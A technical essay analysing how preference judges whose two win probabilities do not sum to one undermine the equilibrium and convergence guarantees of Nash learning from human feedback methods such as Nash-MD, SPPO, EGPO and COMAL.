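# When a preference judge's two answers do not add up to one: effects on Nash learning from human feedback

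## Preference games and why win probabilities are assumed to sum to one

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between pairs of answers. A person, or a model standing in for one, reads a prompt and two answers to it and picks the better one. Training then moves the language model towards answers that do well in such comparisons against those of any other model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) introduced NLHF as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard approach, in which developers first reduce the comparisons to one score per answer and then train the model to score highly.

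NLHF treats training as a two-player game. The theory of that game assumes that the probability that answer a beats answer b and the probability that b beats a sum to one. Quite ordinary judges violate this assumption, though it looks obvious and papers tend to mention it only briefly.

### Policies, win probabilities and cycles

A *policy*, written π, is a language model viewed as a probability distribution: π(y) is the chance that it gives answer y to the prompt at hand. A *preference oracle* is whatever returns the comparison (a pool of people, a trained model, a language model with a suitable prompt), and P(y, y') denotes the probability that the oracle prefers y to y'. If there are n possible answers, these probabilities fill an n × n matrix P. Draw one answer from π and one from a rival policy π'. The chance that π's answer wins is an average of the matrix entries, weighted by how often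 each pair comes up:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) P(y, y') π'(y') = πᵀPπ'

The symbol ≻ means "beats", and πᵀ is π's probabilities written as a row vector. From here on, we consider a single prompt, because averaging over many prompts doesn't change the argument.

RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r(y) and sets the probability that y beats y' to P(y, y') = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))]. P(y, y') and P(y', y) sum to one because each answer's score is fixed before any comparison. However, the scores also rank all answers from best to worst, and a group's preferences may have no such ranking.

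Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, illustrate this with Condorcet's paradox. A third of the population ranks three answers in the order y₁, y₂, y₃, a third in the order y₂, y₃, y₁, and a third in the order y₃, y₁, y₂. Then two thirds prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. A score that agreed with these majorities would have to satisfy r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁), which is impossible. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no exact ties, a score agreeing with every majority exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. In their simulation, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers produced a cycle. Under the random-ranking models they study, with at least three labelers, the chance of a cycle approaches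 one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. Real labelers' rankings may not fit these models.

### Solving a game instead of fitting a score

A *constant-sum game* is a two-player game in which the payoffs always add up to the same number, so whatever one player gains the other loses. A *symmetric game* gives both players the same options and the same payoff rule, so swapping roles changes nothing. A game can have either property without the other. Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, is constant-sum but not symmetric, while the prisoner's dilemma is symmetric but not constant-sum. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best replies to each other, so neither player could gain by switching alone. It is a *symmetric equilibrium* if both players use the same policy, which must then be a best reply to itself.

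The policy that Munos and colleagues look for is

π⋆ = arg max over π of [ min over π' of P(π ≻ π') ]

The *max-min policy* is the candidate π that does best when each candidate is judged against the opponent against which it does worst. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) takes the same objective from social choice theory, where it is called the Minimax Winner.

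The formula fixes what player 1 receives, P(π ≻ π'), and leaves player 2's payoff open. One could give player 2 the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π'), which makes the game constant-sum whatever the matrix contains. Or one could pay player 2 by player 1's own rule, P(π' ≻ π), which makes the game symmetric whatever the matrix contains. Munos and colleagues write these two payoffs as equal. They are equal for all policies exactly when the oracle has the property of *antisymmetry*:

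P(y, y') + P(y', y) = 1 for every pair of answers

The condition covers an answer paired with itself, so P(y, y) = 1/2. In matrix form it reads P + Pᵀ = 11ᵀ, where 11ᵀ is the matrix full of ones. Then

P(π ≻ π') + P(π' ≻ π) = πᵀ(P + Pᵀ)π' = πᵀ11ᵀπ' = 1

because each policy's probabilities sum to one. A single game now has both properties, and much of what makes NLHF attractive comes from having them together.

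The max-min policy π⋆ wins at least half the time against every rival π' (P(π⋆ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2). A policy that plays a copy of itself scores πᵀPπ, which equals 1/2 by antisymmetry. No policy can therefore have a worst case above 1/2, since its opponent can always play the same policy. If the opponent commits first, player 1 can likewise score 1/2 by copying the opponent's policy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of a constant-sum game doesn't depend on who commits first, so the value here is exactly 1/2, and π⋆ guarantees at least that score.

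If π⋆ wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy, then by antisymmetry every policy wins at most half of its comparisons against π⋆. Since π⋆ wins exactly half against itself, no policy does better against π⋆ than π⋆ does, so both players choosing π⋆ is a symmetric equilibrium.

"At least half" can mean exactly half. In the Condorcet example, the equilibrium gives each answer probability 1/3 and scores (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2 against every opponent. An equilibrium policy does not have to randomise. Liu and colleagues show, again setting ties aside, that it gives one answer probability 1 exactly when a majority prefers that answer to each of the others, even if majority preferences among the others form a cycle.

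The equilibrium differs most clearly from a policy that optimises a score when the population is nearly balanced. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three types of people, in shares of 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2, produce a preference cycle. A policy that fully optimises a Bradley–Terry score fitted to this population always gives y₁ if ε is slightly above zero and always gives y₂ if ε is slightly below. The equilibrium gives y₁ and y₂ probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ probability 1/3 − ε, so a small shift in the population changes it only slightly.

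Antisymmetry also halves the training job. The textbook way to find an equilibrium is to let two learners play each other, and with language models that means holding two very large networks in memory and coping with the instability of adversarial training. Swamy and colleagues show that one learner is enough. Start two copies of the same learning algorithm from the same policy. Because the oracle is antisymmetric, both copies face the same loss, so after one step they still hold the same policy, and by induction they always will. The duplicate is redundant, and a developer can use *self-play*: training one policy against its own current or past versions. (The convergence proofs use the identity at other points too.)

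### The regularized game and three update rules

In practice developers keep the trained model near a reference policy μ, usually the model they started from. Munos and colleagues give two reasons: the preference model may be more accurate on answers of the kind μ produces, and μ may be a policy that developers already know to be safe. The leash is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π, μ), the average of log[π(y)/μ(y)] over answers drawn from π. It is zero when π equals μ and grows as π favours answers that μ rarely gives. With a penalty weight τ > 0, the KL strength, player 1's payoff becomes

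P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ)

In the regularized game, each player's KL penalty is added to the other player's payoff. The KL terms cancel when the two payoffs are added, so the payoffs still sum to one if they did in the original game. Munos and colleagues prove that the regularized game has a unique equilibrium, which the unregularized game need not have.

The 50% guarantee now concerns the regularized payoff. Rearranging P_τ(π⋆ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 gives

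P(π⋆ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + τ [KL(π⋆, μ) − KL(π', μ)]

so π⋆ still wins at least half of the plain comparisons against any rival that stays as close to μ as π⋆ does. A rival that strays further may beat it more often than not.

*Nash-MD*, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose for this game, uses a blend of the current policy and the reference, mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηₜτ) · μ(y)^(ηₜτ), where ηₜ is the step size in round t and ∝ means "proportional to". Each round plays against the blend and raises the answers that do well:

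πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) · exp[ηₜ P(y ≻ mₜ)]

Here P(y ≻ mₜ) is the probability that answer y beats an answer drawn from mₜ. The theorem bounds the distance between the equilibrium and the *last iterate*, the policy that training ends with. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, this distance, KL(π⋆, π_T), is at most 8/[τ²(T + 1)] after T rounds. The theorem assumes that training can set the probability of each answer freely, which is an idealisation of a neural network. The bound is also loose when τ is small. At τ = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 rounds to fall to 0.1.

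Swamy and colleagues leave out the reference policy. Their *SPO* (Self-Play Preference Optimization) works with any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss in the long run is no worse than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For single answers to a prompt the version they spell out reduces to

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp[η P(y ≻ πₜ)]

SPO uses a preference scale from −1 to 1, which only changes the step size η. Its guarantee applies to the *average* of the policies π₁, …, π_T, which gets arbitrarily close to the max-min policy if T is large enough. The experiments mainly use simulated control tasks, and none involve language models.

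Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, arrived independently at the same exponential update, under the same name with the abbreviation *SPPO*, and turned it into a regression that a language model can train on. In each round the current model writes several answers per prompt, the oracle compares them, and the next policy is the π that minimises

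E over y from πₜ of ( log[π(y)/πₜ(y)] − η [P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2] )²

An answer gains probability if it wins more than half of its comparisons, loses probability if it wins fewer, and keeps the same probability if it wins exactly half. The 1/2 replaces a normalising constant that takes a lot of computation to estimate. Wu and colleagues prove their theorem for the version with the exact constant. It again applies to the average policy, whose distance from equilibrium shrinks like 1/√T.

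The Condorcet cycle shows how the last policy can differ from the average policy. Suppose the exponential update starts at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Against that policy, y₁ wins 50% of the time, y₂ 45.8% and y₃ 54.2%, so with η = 1 the next policy is about (0.500, 0.240, 0.261). Probability shifts to y₃ because y₃ beats the over-represented y₁. Once y₃ is common enough, probability shifts to y₂, then back to y₁. Individual policies can keep circling the equilibrium while their average converges to it. Deploying the average of T language models would require storing all T and picking one at random for each answer. This is impractical, which is why Munos and colleagues emphasise the last iterate.

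### How authors justify the identity

Much of this structure depends on antisymmetry, which authors justify only briefly. Munos and colleagues state it as an assumption, which is the most careful wording among them. Yet they also suggest starting the preference model from a language model whose prompt lists "answer 1" and "answer 2" and asks which it prefers. Because the answers occupy different positions in the prompt, swapping them could change the reply.

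Swamy and colleagues write that preference functions are antisymmetric "by construction". Their construction rescales a comparison probability P to 2P − 1. The rescaled values for (a, b) and (b, a) add up to 2[P(a, b) + P(b, a) − 1], which is zero only if the original probabilities already summed to one, so rescaling cannot create antisymmetry. The phrase is justified if a single comparison of a and b determines both probabilities, but less so for a language model that compares two outputs on request, which they also list as a possible oracle.

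Two papers from 2026 go further and derive the identity from the fact that P is a probability. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, extend NLHF to players who care about bad tails as well as average win rates. They write that "since P outputs probabilities", P + Pᵀ must equal the matrix of ones, and they say this structure is why training one policy is enough. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, modify SPPO so that near-identical answers get win rates near 1/2. To show that the modified game is still constant-sum, they assume that the oracle "is a valid probability distribution" and conclude that its two values for a pair sum to one. They also say that SPPO's guarantees "rely critically" on the constant-sum structure, which they derive from that assumption.

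The win probabilities from two queries need not sum to one just because each is a valid probability. Consider a *judge*, an oracle that reads two answers in order, and let J(a, b) be the probability that it picks the first-shown answer a over b. If J(a, b) = 0.7 and the judge must choose, it picks b with probability 0.3 in that query. J(b, a) comes from a different query, with b shown first, and no law of probability requires it to be 0.3. If it is 0.5, each query still has a valid distribution over its own two outcomes, but J(a, b) + J(b, a) = 1.2. A judge that always picks the first answer has J = 1 for every query, so the sum is 2. If the judge may also declare a tie, the sum can be less than one even when order has no effect, because neither win probability includes the probability of a tie.

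The two win probabilities for a pair sum to one if both come from a single verdict. This is the case for Liu and colleagues, who define P(y, y') as the share of individuals who prefer y to y' and assume that each individual has one strict ranking of all the answers. Everyone who does not prefer y to y' then prefers y' to y, so the shares must sum to one. Wu and colleagues define P(y, y') as the expected value of a 0-or-1 verdict on whether y beats y'. This definition ensures that P is a probability, but it does not specify whether the verdict on (y', y) is the same verdict reversed or a new one.

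### Measuring the failure

The *antisymmetry gap* is the matrix

D = P + Pᵀ − 1

where the 1 now stands for the matrix of ones. It is zero everywhere exactly when the oracle is antisymmetric. Its entries lie between −1 and 1, and D(a, b) always equals D(b, a). Any oracle then splits into a constant and two matrices,

P = 1/2 + K + S, with K = (P − Pᵀ)/2 and S = D/2

The *skew part* K changes sign when the answers trade places, K(b, a) = −K(a, b), as an honest win margin should. The *symmetric part* S stays the same under the swap and holds everything that antisymmetry forbids. Here is the arithmetic for two answers, with the off-diagonal values from the judge above and made-up values for an answer against itself:

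| Pair | P | D | K | S | 1/2 + K + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| (a, b) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| (b, a) | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| (b, b) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The same split applies to policies as well as answers. For any two policies π and π', the two win probabilities sum to 1 + πᵀDπ'. When a policy is played against itself, the skew terms cancel, so it wins with probability 1/2 + πᵀSπ. For the policy that gives a and b equally often, this probability is 0.5 + (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.575.

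## What the convergence proofs lose when the sum is not one

When D is not zero, the two definitions of player 2's payoff give different games. If player 2 receives its own win probability, the game is symmetric, but the payoffs add up to 1 + πᵀDπ' = 1 + 2πᵀSπ', which varies with the policies. If player 2 receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'), the game is constant-sum, but player 1 is rewarded for answers that win in the first position of P(y, y'), while player 2 is rewarded for answers that are hard to beat in the second.

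The NLHF objective belongs to the constant-sum game, because its minimum over π' describes an opponent whose payoff is 1 − P(π ≻ π'). Self-play updates raise answers according to P(y ≻ πₜ) and don't reward an answer y for a low P(πₜ ≻ y), so they belong to the symmetric game. Munos and colleagues move from the first game to the second in a single line of their uniqueness proof, where they rewrite the max-min problem as a game in which both players receive P, a step that is valid only if the oracle is antisymmetric.

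The extra terms and thresholds below come from redoing each convergence proof with a general matrix P, in which the two preference probabilities for a pair need not sum to one. They show how much each proof depends on that sum. The derivations are short and are not published results. Like the original theorems, they assume that training can set the probability of each answer freely.

### Two games, two solutions

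A made-up oracle with two answers shows how far apart the games can be. Each entry is the probability that the row answer beats the column answer:

| | against answer 1 | against answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| answer 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| answer 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The gap D is 0.2 when either answer is compared with itself and −0.25 when the two answers are compared with each other. In the symmetric game, always giving answer 1 is an equilibrium, because answer 1 wins 60% of the time against itself and a player who switched to answer 2 would win 55%. Always giving answer 2 is also an equilibrium. Self-play with the exponential update ends at answer 1 if the starting policy gives that answer more than 8/9 of the time, and at answer 2 if it gives answer 1 less than 8/9 of the time.

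A model that ends at answer 1 has a poor worst case in the constant-sum game, since it wins only 20% of the time against answer 2. Player 1's best policy gives answer 1 with probability 1/9 and answer 2 with probability 8/9, which guarantees a win rate of 55.6%. Player 2's best policy reverses these probabilities. Because the players use different policies at this equilibrium, one learner playing itself cannot represent both. Each policy mixes only two answers, whereas Liu and colleagues note in their work on Condorcet cycles that, without ties, an equilibrium of an antisymmetric oracle uses either one answer or at least three.

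How much of the 50% guarantee remains depends on the game. In the constant-sum game, the max-min policy wins with probability at least 1/2 − max|D|/2 against any opponent, where max|D| is the largest absolute entry of D. This is because player 1 can play the equilibrium policy of the antisymmetric oracle 1/2 + K, which wins at least half the time under that oracle, and S can lower this probability by at most max|D|/2. The max-min policy's worst case is at least as good.

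A symmetric equilibrium π⋆ comes with a weaker promise. By definition, no rival does better against π⋆ than π⋆ does against itself, so P(π ≻ π⋆) ≤ 1/2 + π⋆ᵀSπ⋆. Under antisymmetry one would subtract both sides from one and obtain the 50% guarantee. With a gap, the subtraction gives

P(π⋆ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 + 2π⋆ᵀSπ − π⋆ᵀSπ⋆

and the right-hand side can be as low as 1/2 − (3/2)max|D|. This bound is attainable: if the 0.55 in the table were 0.60, answer 1 would still be a best reply to itself, max|D| would be 0.2, and answer 1 would win exactly 1/2 − 0.3 = 20% of the time against answer 2.

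### Uniqueness now depends on the KL strength

The KL penalty curves each player's payoff downwards as its policy changes, so two distant policies can't both be optimal and the regularized game has a unique equilibrium. Antisymmetry ensures that the win probabilities don't cancel this curvature.

Munos and colleagues compare two candidate equilibria, (π₁, π₁') and (π₂, π₂'). They take the payoff gradients at both, subtract one set from the other, and multiply by the differences between the policies. If the result is negative whenever the candidates differ, a theorem of Rosen's implies that only one equilibrium exists. The win probabilities enter the result as

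[P(π₁ ≻ π₁') + P(π₁' ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂') + P(π₂' ≻ π₂)]
− [P(π₂ ≻ π₁') + P(π₁' ≻ π₂) + P(π₁ ≻ π₂') + P(π₂' ≻ π₁)]

Each bracket contains two pairs of opposite comparisons. Under antisymmetry each pair sums to one, so both brackets equal 2 and cancel. The remaining term is −τ times the sum of four KL divergences, which is negative unless the candidates coincide.

With a gap, every pair sums to one plus a term in D. Write δ = π₁ − π₂ and δ' = π₁' − π₂' for the differences between policies. The brackets then leave

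δᵀDδ' = 2δᵀSδ'

which can be positive. To compare it with the penalty, let ‖δ‖ be the sum of the absolute values of δ's entries. The leftover is at most max|D| · ‖δ‖ · ‖δ'‖, which is at most max|D| · (‖δ‖² + ‖δ'‖²)/2. Pinsker's inequality, KL(p, q) ≥ ‖p − q‖²/2, implies that the four divergences add up to at least ‖δ‖² + ‖δ'‖². The whole expression is therefore at most

(max|D|/2 − τ) · (‖δ‖² + ‖δ'‖²)

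so the equilibrium is unique if **max|D| < 2τ**.

The factor 2 cannot be improved in general. Take two answers, a reference policy that gives each half the time, and an oracle under which an answer beats itself with probability 1/2 + d/2 and beats the other answer with probability 1/2 − d/2. Every entry of D is then d or −d. If x is the difference between the two answers' probabilities, a symmetric equilibrium must satisfy

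log[(1 + x)/(1 − x)] = dx/τ

For d up to 2τ, the only solution is x = 0, an even split. Above 2τ, two more solutions appear. At τ = 0.1 and d = 0.3, one equilibrium gives the first answer about 93% of the time and another about 7%. Neither answer is better than the other, so where self-play ends depends only on the starting point.

In practice τ is small. In their summarization experiments, Munos and colleagues tried values of 0.02, 0.01, 0.008 and 0.005 and chose 0.008. At that value, the condition requires the two win probabilities of every pair to sum to between 0.984 and 1.016. Even at 0.02, the range is 0.96 to 1.04.

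We cannot tell from their published win rates how large the gap was. They evaluated policies with PaLM 2, a large language model that was given two numbered summaries and could have been sensitive to the numbering. Yet in their table of results, the two entries for each pair of policies sum to exactly 1.000, and each policy scores exactly 0.500 against itself. Separate estimates from 2,000 comparisons each would rarely agree so well, so they probably measured each pair once and calculated the other entry by subtraction.

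The constant-sum game does not have this problem. If player 2 receives 1 − P, the two win-probability terms in the same calculation are δᵀPδ' and −δᵀPδ', which cancel for any matrix P. The regularized max-min problem therefore has a unique solution even when the judge is badly inconsistent. Finding it generally takes two learners because the players' policies differ.

### Nash-MD and EGPO can absorb a gap smaller than τ

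A unique equilibrium is of little use if training doesn't reach it. For Nash-MD, let π⋆ now be a symmetric equilibrium of the regularized game. One always exists, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the best reply to a policy changes continuously with that policy. Let m be the blend of πₜ and μ that Nash-MD plays against in round t, and η the step size. Before using antisymmetry, Munos and colleagues reach the bound

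KL(π⋆, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π⋆, πₜ) + ηB + 2η²

B = P(m ≻ m) − P(π⋆ ≻ m) + τ KL(π⋆, μ) − τ KL(m, μ)

The factor 1 − ητ brings the policy closer to equilibrium in each round, and 2η² becomes negligible as the step size falls. The convergence proof therefore depends on B being zero or negative.

Munos and colleagues use two facts to show that B is at most zero. The first is P(m ≻ m) = 1/2, which turns B into 1/2 − P_τ(π⋆ ≻ m). The second is the equilibrium's guarantee that P_τ(π⋆ ≻ m) ≥ 1/2. When the judge's two answers don't add up to one, m may beat itself more or less than half the time. The guarantee fails too, because a symmetric equilibrium only limits how well m does against π⋆, and that no longer determines how well π⋆ does against m.

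The replacement starts from the formula for a best reply under a KL penalty, π⋆(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp[P(y ≻ π⋆)/τ]. Taking logarithms and averaging over answers from any policy π gives

P(π ≻ π⋆) − τ KL(π, μ) = P(π⋆ ≻ π⋆) − τ KL(π⋆, μ) − τ KL(π, π⋆)

In words, a player who deviates from π⋆ to π loses exactly τ KL(π, π⋆). Setting π = m and substituting into B collects the four win probabilities into (m − π⋆)ᵀP(m − π⋆). The constant 1/2 drops out because the entries of m − π⋆ sum to zero, and the skew part drops out because K contributes zero whenever the same vector stands on both sides. This leaves

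**B = (m − π⋆)ᵀS(m − π⋆) − τ KL(m, π⋆)**

Either of two conditions makes B zero or negative. The first is that δᵀSδ ≤ 0 for every difference δ between two policies (S is negative semidefinite on such differences), whatever the size of the gap. The second is that max|D| ≤ τ, because the S term is at most max|D| · KL(m, π⋆) by Pinsker's inequality. Under either condition, the rest of the proof is unchanged, and the last policy satisfies the original bound of 8/[τ²(T + 1)]. At τ = 0.008, the second condition requires the two win probabilities to sum to between 0.992 and 1.008.

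When the gap is between τ and 2τ, the equilibrium is still unique, but this argument doesn't establish convergence. Near the equilibrium and with small steps, KL(m, π⋆) and KL(π⋆, πₜ) are almost equal, so the two terms in τ add together and training should converge locally for gaps up to 2τ. Proving convergence from any starting point would take another argument.

For larger gaps, the recursion only keeps KL(π⋆, πₜ) below about 2max|D|/τ in the long run. With max|D| = 0.2 and τ = 0.008, that bound is 50, so the trained model could give typical equilibrium answers e⁵⁰ times too rarely and still satisfy it. Training might still succeed, but the convergence theorem gives no useful guarantee for a judge whose two win probabilities sum to 1.2.

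The same trade-off appears in a faster method. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, take a trial step in each round, measure win probabilities against the trial policy, and use them for the real step from the original policy. With exact win probabilities and a small enough step size, they prove that

KL(π⋆, π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)ᵀ KL(π⋆, π₀)

The superscript T is the number of rounds, so the error falls by a constant factor per round, whereas Nash-MD's bound falls like 1/T. The step size must be at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible answers. For a language model n is enormous, so the factor in the theorem is extremely close to one.

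Zhou and colleagues use P + Pᵀ = 1 to show that both players have the same best-reply formula, which lets them keep a single policy. They use it again in the convergence proof, where a lemma states that (p − q)ᵀP(p − q) = 0 for any two policies p and q. Without antisymmetry, the right-hand side is (p − q)ᵀS(p − q). Their recursion also contains a term −ητ KL(p, π⋆), where p is the trial policy, which they can discard. If this term is kept, it absorbs the S term whenever max|D| ≤ τ, and the bound above holds as stated.

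However, their theorem also covers the *duality gap*, the total amount that the two players could gain by deviating in the constant-sum game. Here a small D does not help. The proof needs player 2 to lose τ KL(π, π⋆) by deviating from π⋆ to π. With an antisymmetry gap, the loss becomes

τ KL(π, π⋆) + (π − π⋆)ᵀDπ⋆

The second term dominates for small deviations because it shrinks in proportion to the deviation, while the KL term shrinks with its square. If Dπ⋆ differs between answers, player 2 can gain from some small deviation, so the duality gap stays above zero. EGPO can therefore converge at its full speed to a policy that doesn't solve the max-min problem.

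Zhou and colleagues' result on noisy comparisons doesn't cover this case either. They show that random errors in the estimated win probabilities add only a constant term to the bound, provided the errors average to zero given the current policy. An antisymmetry gap shifts that average by Sπ, and more samples do not remove the shift.

### Without a KL penalty there is nothing to absorb the gap

SPO has no reference policy and so no term in τ. Swamy and colleagues replace two copies of the learner with one, which is valid only if both copies have the same loss up to a constant. In round t, with current policy pₜ, the first copy's loss for an answer y is −P(y ≻ pₜ). The second copy's loss is P(pₜ ≻ y), which equals 1 − P(y ≻ pₜ) plus the entry of Dpₜ for y. Unless that entry is the same for every answer, the two copies' policies diverge, and a single learner can no longer replace both.

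One can still analyse the single learner directly. Let p̄ be the average of the policies p₁, …, p_T, and let Reg(T) be the learner's regret, the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. By definition, no fixed policy's average win rate against p₁, …, p_T exceeds the learner's own average score by more than Reg(T)/T. A policy's average win rate against all the pₜ is its win rate against p̄. The learner's own average score is the mean of 1/2 + pₜᵀSpₜ, whereas p̄ scores 1/2 + p̄ᵀSp̄ against itself. Subtracting gives

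max over p of P(p ≻ p̄) − P(p̄ ≻ p̄) ≤ Reg(T)/T + mean over t of (pₜ − p̄)ᵀS(pₜ − p̄)

The left-hand side is the *equilibrium gap*, the most a player could gain by switching away from p̄ when the opponent plays p̄. Swamy and colleagues' theorem has 2Reg(T)/T because they count both players' possible gains. On their preference scale from −1 to 1, the S term is twice as large.

The S term works like a variance. It vanishes if the policies settle down, is zero or negative if S is negative semidefinite on differences, and never exceeds max|D|. This loss is much milder than Nash-MD's, where max|D| is divided by a small τ. But the two guarantees bound different quantities. SPO's bounds how much anyone can gain by deviating, which can be small even for a policy far from any equilibrium, and it applies only to the average policy.

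*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to make the last policy converge to an equilibrium of the unregularized game. The method repeatedly solves a game regularized around the current policy and makes the solution the new reference policy. In a synthetic game with three answers, it was the only one of five methods that converged to the equilibrium. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, it won at least 60.2% of comparisons against every other method tested, according to the oracle.

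COMAL's inner loop, which solves each regularized game, can tolerate a gap in the same way as EGPO. Liu and colleagues split the change per step into three terms and set the third to zero because the game is zero-sum. With a gap, the third term is −δᵀSδ, where δ is the difference between the next policy and the solution. They also drop a helpful KL term, and keeping it is enough to offset the third term if max|D| ≤ τ.

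The outer loop has no such reserve. Let π⋆ be an equilibrium of the unregularized game, ν the current reference policy and π the solution of the game regularized around ν. Liu and colleagues show that moving the reference from ν to π never takes it further from π⋆:

KL(π⋆, π) ≤ KL(π⋆, ν) − KL(π, ν)

The proof uses P(π ≻ π) = 1/2 and P(π⋆ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2. With a general P and a symmetric equilibrium π⋆, the right-hand side gains a term

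(1/τ)(π − π⋆)ᵀS(π − π⋆)

and the only thing to set against it is KL(π, ν), the distance moved in the current round, which is small when progress is slow. If S is positive in some direction, no size of gap is small enough to guarantee that each round helps. Increasing τ doesn't solve this, because a stronger penalty also shortens the distance moved.

COMAL may still converge with such an oracle. If it does, and the limit still gives some probability to every answer available to the initial policy, then the limit is a symmetric equilibrium. Liu and colleagues' argument shows that no rival does better against the limit than the limit does against itself. To get the 50% guarantee that motivates the method, they then infer from "every rival wins at most half against this policy" that "this policy wins at least half against every rival", which requires antisymmetry.

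Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), which Liu and colleagues also implement, avoids the inner loop by extrapolating from the win probabilities of the last two rounds. The usual proof that its last policy converges in an unregularized game relies on the equilibrium doing at least as well against the current policy π as π does against itself. For a symmetric equilibrium, this can fail by up to (π − π⋆)ᵀS(π − π⋆), and again no KL term offsets the shortfall.

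### Which gaps do harm

In all of these proofs, D matters only through its effect on differences between policies, so its size alone is a poor guide to how much it weakens the convergence guarantees.

A constant gap, such as one from a judge that gives the first-shown answer a fixed bonus, is harmless. If D(y, y') = c for every pair, then every win probability is c/2 higher than under the antisymmetric oracle 1/2 + K. Each answer gains the same amount, so best replies do not change, and the exponential updates cancel the constant when they normalise the probabilities. Only the benchmark changes, because an equilibrium policy whose answer is shown first now wins at least 1/2 + c/2 of its comparisons instead of at least 1/2.

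Implementations that hard-code 1/2 need a little care. Munos and colleagues subtract 1/2 from each preference in their neural-network version of Nash-MD to reduce the variance of the gradient. Subtracting any constant leaves the expected gradient the same, so a constant gap c at worst makes training noisier. SPPO's regression, by contrast, uses 1/2 to approximate a normalising constant, and the right approximation would be 1/2 + c/2.

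A gap may also be a sum of one contribution per answer, D(y, y') = a(y) + a(y'). Such a *separable* gap arises if, say, a judge favours whichever answer comes first and does so more strongly when either answer is long. The oracle is then

P(y, y') = 1/2 + K(y, y') + a(y)/2 + a(y')/2

The last term depends only on the opponent's answer, so a player can't influence it. Changing its sign therefore doesn't change any best reply, and the result, 1/2 + K(y, y') + [a(y) − a(y')]/2, satisfies the antisymmetry identity. Some of its values may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which affects constants in the theorems but not the cancellations. Self-play methods therefore converge as well as they do when the sum is one, however large the gap.

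But the policy they converge to changes, because the term a(y)/2 acts as a reward for giving answer y, regardless of which answer is better. At equilibrium, π⋆(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp[P(y ≻ π⋆)/τ], so a weak penalty (small τ) magnifies the reward. Suppose two answers would otherwise be equally likely, but a(y) is 0.02 higher for one of them. At τ = 0.008, the reward makes that answer exp(0.02/0.016) ≈ 3.5 times as likely as the other. A convergence plot would not reveal this, because training looks the same as it would with an antisymmetric oracle.

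A gap is separable exactly when

D(y₁, y₃) + D(y₂, y₄) = D(y₁, y₄) + D(y₂, y₃)

for all choices of four answers, including repeated ones. For other gaps, one can subtract a separable part first. With r(y) the average of D(y, y') over y' and r̄ the average over all pairs, the remainder is D(y, y') − r(y) − r(y') + r̄. The thresholds of τ and 2τ apply to this remainder, because the separable part has no effect on differences between policies. This may rescue the convergence guarantee for an oracle with a large gap. It does not remove the hidden reward.

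Any other gap can break uniqueness or convergence, and the sign of δᵀSδ determines which is at risk. The favourable case is what evolutionary game theory calls a *stable* or *contractive* game, in which (π − π')ᵀ(Pπ − Pπ') ≤ 0 for all policies π and π'. For a preference oracle, the left-hand side equals δᵀSδ because K cancels. The condition means that shifting probability towards some answers makes them less rewarding relative to the answers that lose probability, so the shift tends to undo itself. For an antisymmetric oracle, the condition holds with equality for every pair of policies.

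Stability is enough for self-play but not for two separate learners. Reversing the sign of d in the earlier example with two equal answers makes an answer beat itself with probability 1/2 − d/2 and the other answer with probability 1/2 + d/2. The even split is then the only symmetric equilibrium. But if d > 2τ, there are also two equilibria in which one player mostly gives the first answer and the other mostly gives the second. Training two models against each other could lead to either of these equilibria, but a single policy playing itself can't reach them.

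When δᵀSδ is positive for some differences, a change of policy can reinforce itself. To see why, write out both players' payoffs in the symmetric game:

- player 1 receives 1/2 + πᵀKπ' + πᵀSπ'
- player 2 receives 1/2 − πᵀKπ' + πᵀSπ'

K describes a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and S describes a *common-interest game*, in which both players gain or lose together. Game theorists use decompositions of this kind to separate conflict from coordination, though separable gaps can be treated as either. In self-play both players are the same model, so the common interest lets the model raise its own payoff without giving better answers, by moving towards answers for which its win rate against itself, 1/2 + πᵀSπ, is high. If K were zero, self-play with small steps would only increase this win rate, and it could stop at any local maximum.

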